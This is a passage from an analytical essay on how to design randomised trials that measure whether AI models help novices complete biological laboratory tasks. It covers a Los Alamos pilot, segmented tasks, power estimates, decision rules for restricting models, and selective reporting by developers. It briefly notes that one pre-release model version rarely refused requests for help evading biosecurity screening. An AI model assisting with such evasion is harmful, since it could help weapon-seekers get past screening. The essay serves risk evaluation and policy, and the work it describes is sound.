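OpenAI seems to rely more on testing models without users. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, all apparently of the model alone. The GPT-6.2 tests that Turner describes also appear to test only the model.

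### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller study than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, but it shows why task design matters. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The task took three days, and participants had to pass each day's work before starting the next. Anyone who failed could try a second time.

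| | Internet (5 people) | AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 on the first attempt | 4 | 5 |
| Passed day 2 on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Passed day 3 and finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, with the protein confirmed by a laboratory test | 2 | 3 |

Small trials can produce large-looking differences by chance. If AI made no difference and four of ten people were going to finish anyway, randomly splitting the ten into two groups of five would produce a gap at least as large as three finishers against one about half the time. Even five finishers against one would barely be significant (P = 0.048).

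Staff also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let the researchers see more of each person's work but makes the completion rates hard to interpret. If internet users got stuck more often, they would have received more help, and the difference between the arms would have shrunk. The researchers caution against treating the high success rate in the internet arm as what people could achieve alone.

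Watching participants revealed two problems that counting how many finished would have missed. Some people found o1's answers so long that reading them slowed their work. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers received instructions from a model that could see and speak to press red buttons on machines that had none.

The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description rather than statistical power. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a group of about 100 people to detect uplift that occurs 1 per cent of the time. A group that size would have only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such case, and raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 300 people. Description helps to explain a difference between the trial arms, but someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether the difference could be due to chance.

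### Dividing the task into segments

The Los Alamos researchers recommend segmented tasks, in which people can attempt each stage even if they failed the one before. Only four of their ten participants reached day 3 on the first attempt. If staff had given everyone correctly prepared material each morning, all ten could have attempted day 3. This would have more than doubled the data on that stage and kept the comparison there randomised.

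Segmentation also eases a conflict over how hard the task should be. The Los Alamos researchers want a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easier one leaves little room for uplift. But when few people succeed, the estimates are imprecise. A segmented task can be very hard as a whole while each stage is easy enough for about half of people to pass.

Giving participants good material after a failure makes the trial less realistic, because an attacker has nobody to supply it. In a real project, slightly careless work on the first day can ruin the second day's work, and a fresh start removes that effect. It also lets someone continue who would have given up after the first failure. Telling participants what the stages are does part of their planning for them, and planning may be where AI helps most.

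For these reasons, multiplying the pass rates of separate stages could overstate how many people would finish the whole task. It could also understate the number, because people who do well at one stage tend to do well at the next. Researchers can learn which error is larger only by testing the same task both in separate stages and from start to finish.

### A trial that would measure everything

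One design would randomise people twice, first to the internet or AI, and then to the whole task or its separate stages. Suppose 300 people take part, all with the basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's threshold. The harmless task has four stages and lasts up to eight weeks. In both the internet and AI arms, 90 people attempt the whole task without help from staff and 60 attempt the stages separately.

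| Quantity | Who provides it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Completion (primary endpoint) | Whole-task group | Share whose product passes an objective test |
| Ordinal progress | Whole-task group | Furthest step reached, from a list fixed in advance |
| Time to completion | Whole-task group | Days until success, including people who never finish |
| Effect of AI at each stage | Separate-stages group | Pass rate when everyone starts with correct material |
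| Learning rate | Separate-stages group | Scores on five attempts at each stage |
| Unassisted skill | Separate-stages group | Scores a week after everyone loses access to AI |

Each step should have a strict definition. The laboratory trial scored planning steps too generously, so participants should pass one only if what they used could have worked. Scorers should not know which participants had access to AI.

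Everyone in the separate-stages group would make all five attempts, even after succeeding. Otherwise the most able people would leave early and distort the learning curve. In the final test, people would work without the AI. They would repeat one stage with their notes and old AI conversations, to show what someone could do after losing access to the AI midway through a project. They would also try a new but related stage without those materials, to show what they have learned. Paying people for success would reduce the risk that they stop trying once the AI is gone.

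The trial would need a pilot to adjust the difficulty until about a quarter of people finish with the internet alone. With 90 people per arm, it would then have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 50 per cent. In the other group, with 60 people per arm, the chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 75 per cent at any one stage would be about 83 per cent. The trial could easily miss smaller effects.

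#### One planned analysis

If researchers tested all six quantities separately, and AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 26 per cent. They could instead register two tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent. One would compare completion. The other would use a single model for every attempt in the separate-stages group while people still have access to AI:

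logit p = ability + ease of stage + (b + bₖ) × AI + (c + d × AI) × earlier attempts

Here p is the chance of passing an attempt. The average effect of AI on a first attempt is b, and bₖ adjusts it for stage k. The improvement per attempt with the internet alone is c, and d is the extra improvement with AI. The test checks whether all the AI terms could be zero. The ability term stops the model from treating five attempts by one person as if they came from five people.

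Dividing the false-alarm rate between two tests would lower the power of the completion test only from about 95 to 91 per cent. The researchers would report the other quantities as estimates with intervals. They would also compare the completion rate predicted from the separate stages with the rate in the whole-task group. If the two rates agreed, later trials could save time by using the stages alone.

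#### Applying the 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) contains 33 guidelines that would improve this design. They include using the same model version throughout the trial, recording participants' experience with AI, and planning any comparison between experienced and inexperienced users beforehand. The paper also recommends a strict false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent for new claims, which would reduce the power for completion to about 78 per cent.

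The guidelines also include a warning that AI can make people faster without making them more skilled. Trials should therefore report time to completion alongside unassisted skill, never in place of it.

They also offer a template for reporting results. A claim should name the people, the task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period, and state what would need further evidence. "AI helps novices make weapons" is too vague. "Access to this model raised completion of this task from 25 to 40 per cent over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone" is nearly complete, but still needs an uncertainty interval and a description of the participants.

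The guidelines are new, and nobody has yet shown that following them produces better trials. But most come from fields with long experience of running experiments, and the less familiar ones, such as fixing the model version, address problems that have already affected uplift trials.

### Acting on a partial signal

Suppose developers build 100 models, and 20 of them would greatly increase the number of novices who can finish a dangerous task. Partial progress rises in trials of 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the others. Because the trials are small, completion rises detectably for only half of the dangerous models. It also rises detectably for 5 per cent of the others. A follow-up test of the bottleneck step is right 90 per cent of the time. The table compares five rules, assuming that errors on different tests are unrelated.

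| When to restrict a model | Missed warnings (20 dangerous models) | False alarms (80 other models) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rises | 10 | 4 |
| Partial progress rises | 2 | 32 |
| Either rises | 1 | 34 |
| Both rise | 11 | 2 |
| Partial progress rises, and the follow-up test confirms the danger | 4 | 3 |

The two-step rule has the best balance, but it requires 50 follow-up tests and misses four dangerous models. If a missed warning does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm, restricting a model when either measure rises does less harm overall, even ignoring the burden of follow-up tests. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the ratio may be far higher than ten.

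A compromise is to restrict a model when either measure rises, and to lift the restriction only if a follow-up test is negative. Most restrictions caused by false alarms would then last weeks instead of indefinitely. A developer could write this into a threshold, for example by promising a follow-up test whenever people pass the bottleneck step twice as often with a new model as with the internet.

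A false alarm harms the developer, which loses sales, and the students, doctors and researchers whose harmless questions the model refuses. A missed warning mostly harms the public, including people who have never used the model and had no say in its release. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to choose a rule that misses too many dangers, which is a reason for someone else to set the rule. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds that trigger increasing levels of oversight.

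Developers can also make false alarms less harmful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes offering one model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Under such a scheme, legitimate researchers affected by a restriction can apply for access instead of losing it entirely, though this does little for a student working alone.

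### Trials that outlast the models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between the beginning of September and 9 November 2026. An eight-week trial that started when Mythos 5.1 was released would have ended after the release of Opus 5.5 and two weeks before that of Mythos 5.2.

Outside testers have far less than eight weeks before a release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess its ability to do AI research. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release and delivered its first findings within four days (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported that one version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. An eight-week trial would have finished too late to influence the release in this way.

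Rushing evaluations also has drawbacks. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late in 2024, then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing.

#### Slow trials and quick tests

Luca Righetti's essay for METR proposes using large trials to check whether quick tests can be trusted, while developers continue to run the quick tests on every model. He puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, similar to leading biology benchmarks, and considers skilled staff the scarcer resource. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year.

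He also suggests that a trial could run continuously, with new participants trying new models as they appear. If 30 people joined each month, half of them in each arm, and the model changed every two months, each model would have only 30 users and 30 internet users for comparison. The chance of detecting a doubling from 25 to 50 per cent would then be about 54 per cent. Comparing the model's 30 users with all 90 internet users from six months would raise this to about 69 per cent, provided the internet had not become more helpful in the meantime.

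Vaccaro and colleagues would predict uplift from benchmark scores:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. They would run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. But there have been few trials so far, and a formula with five benchmarks can fit five trials perfectly even if the benchmarks are irrelevant. The formula may also fail when people begin to use AI in a new way, as happened when coding agents took over work that people with chatbots could not finish.

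The Los Alamos researchers suggest building the benchmark from the trial. They would find the moments when AI helped or misled people, then give later models the same pictures, questions and mistakes. This seems more promising when there are few trials, because each trial provides many such moments. A measure of partial progress would show where to look for these moments.

Partial measures could also shorten the human trials. The whole task could not fit into the three weeks that SecureBio had, but a stage lasting two or three days could, if earlier work had identified the bottleneck and a laboratory had materials and volunteers ready.

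#### Releases that can't be undone

Righetti argues that trials twice a year are acceptable only when a developer can reverse its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch to tighter safeguards after a bad result, as long as it has already built and tested them. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, even if a later trial gives a bad result, so a partial signal before release should count for more.

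Developers can also make time for trials by pausing releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause of a few months would be long enough for an eight-week trial if the laboratory and participants were ready when the pause began.

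### Choosing the result that looks safest

A trial with several measures gives a developer several chances to find a reassuring result. Suppose a model improves five outcomes, and the trial has a 70 per cent chance of detecting each improvement. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one shows no significant effect is 83 per cent. Outcomes from the same people are related, so the chance would be lower, but a developer could still often report that AI "did not significantly increase" at least one outcome.

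The laboratory trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. A company could truthfully report that slightly fewer people finished with AI if it wanted to reassure the public, or that AI users got further at 21 of 22 steps if it wanted to sell the same model to universities.

A developer can also influence the result through the trial's design. If the task is so hard that nobody finishes, or so easy that nearly everyone does, completion rates will show little uplift. A short trial can miss a rise in completion, and a long one can miss a gain in speed. There are innocent reasons for all of these choices, so a developer can skew the result without being dishonest.

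Pre-registration limits the problem only if the plan includes the decision as well as the analysis. The plan should state which results would lead to restrictions, and the developer should report every registered measure each time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes review plans before anyone collects data and keep them in a secure register, so that sensitive details aren't published. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* goes further by basing confidence in a result partly on whether outsiders have checked the data and repeated the analysis.

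Developers should also have to provide evidence when they claim a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether a trial has ruled out any effect large enough to matter. A developer could claim that a model gives no dangerous uplift only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift lay below a limit chosen in advance.

The limit chosen as the smallest effect of concern can determine whether a trial rules out dangerous uplift. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks ran from 0.24 to 2.62. That rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of such a limit, but not a doubling. A developer that set its own limit after seeing the interval could always pass, so an outside body should set it before the trial begins.
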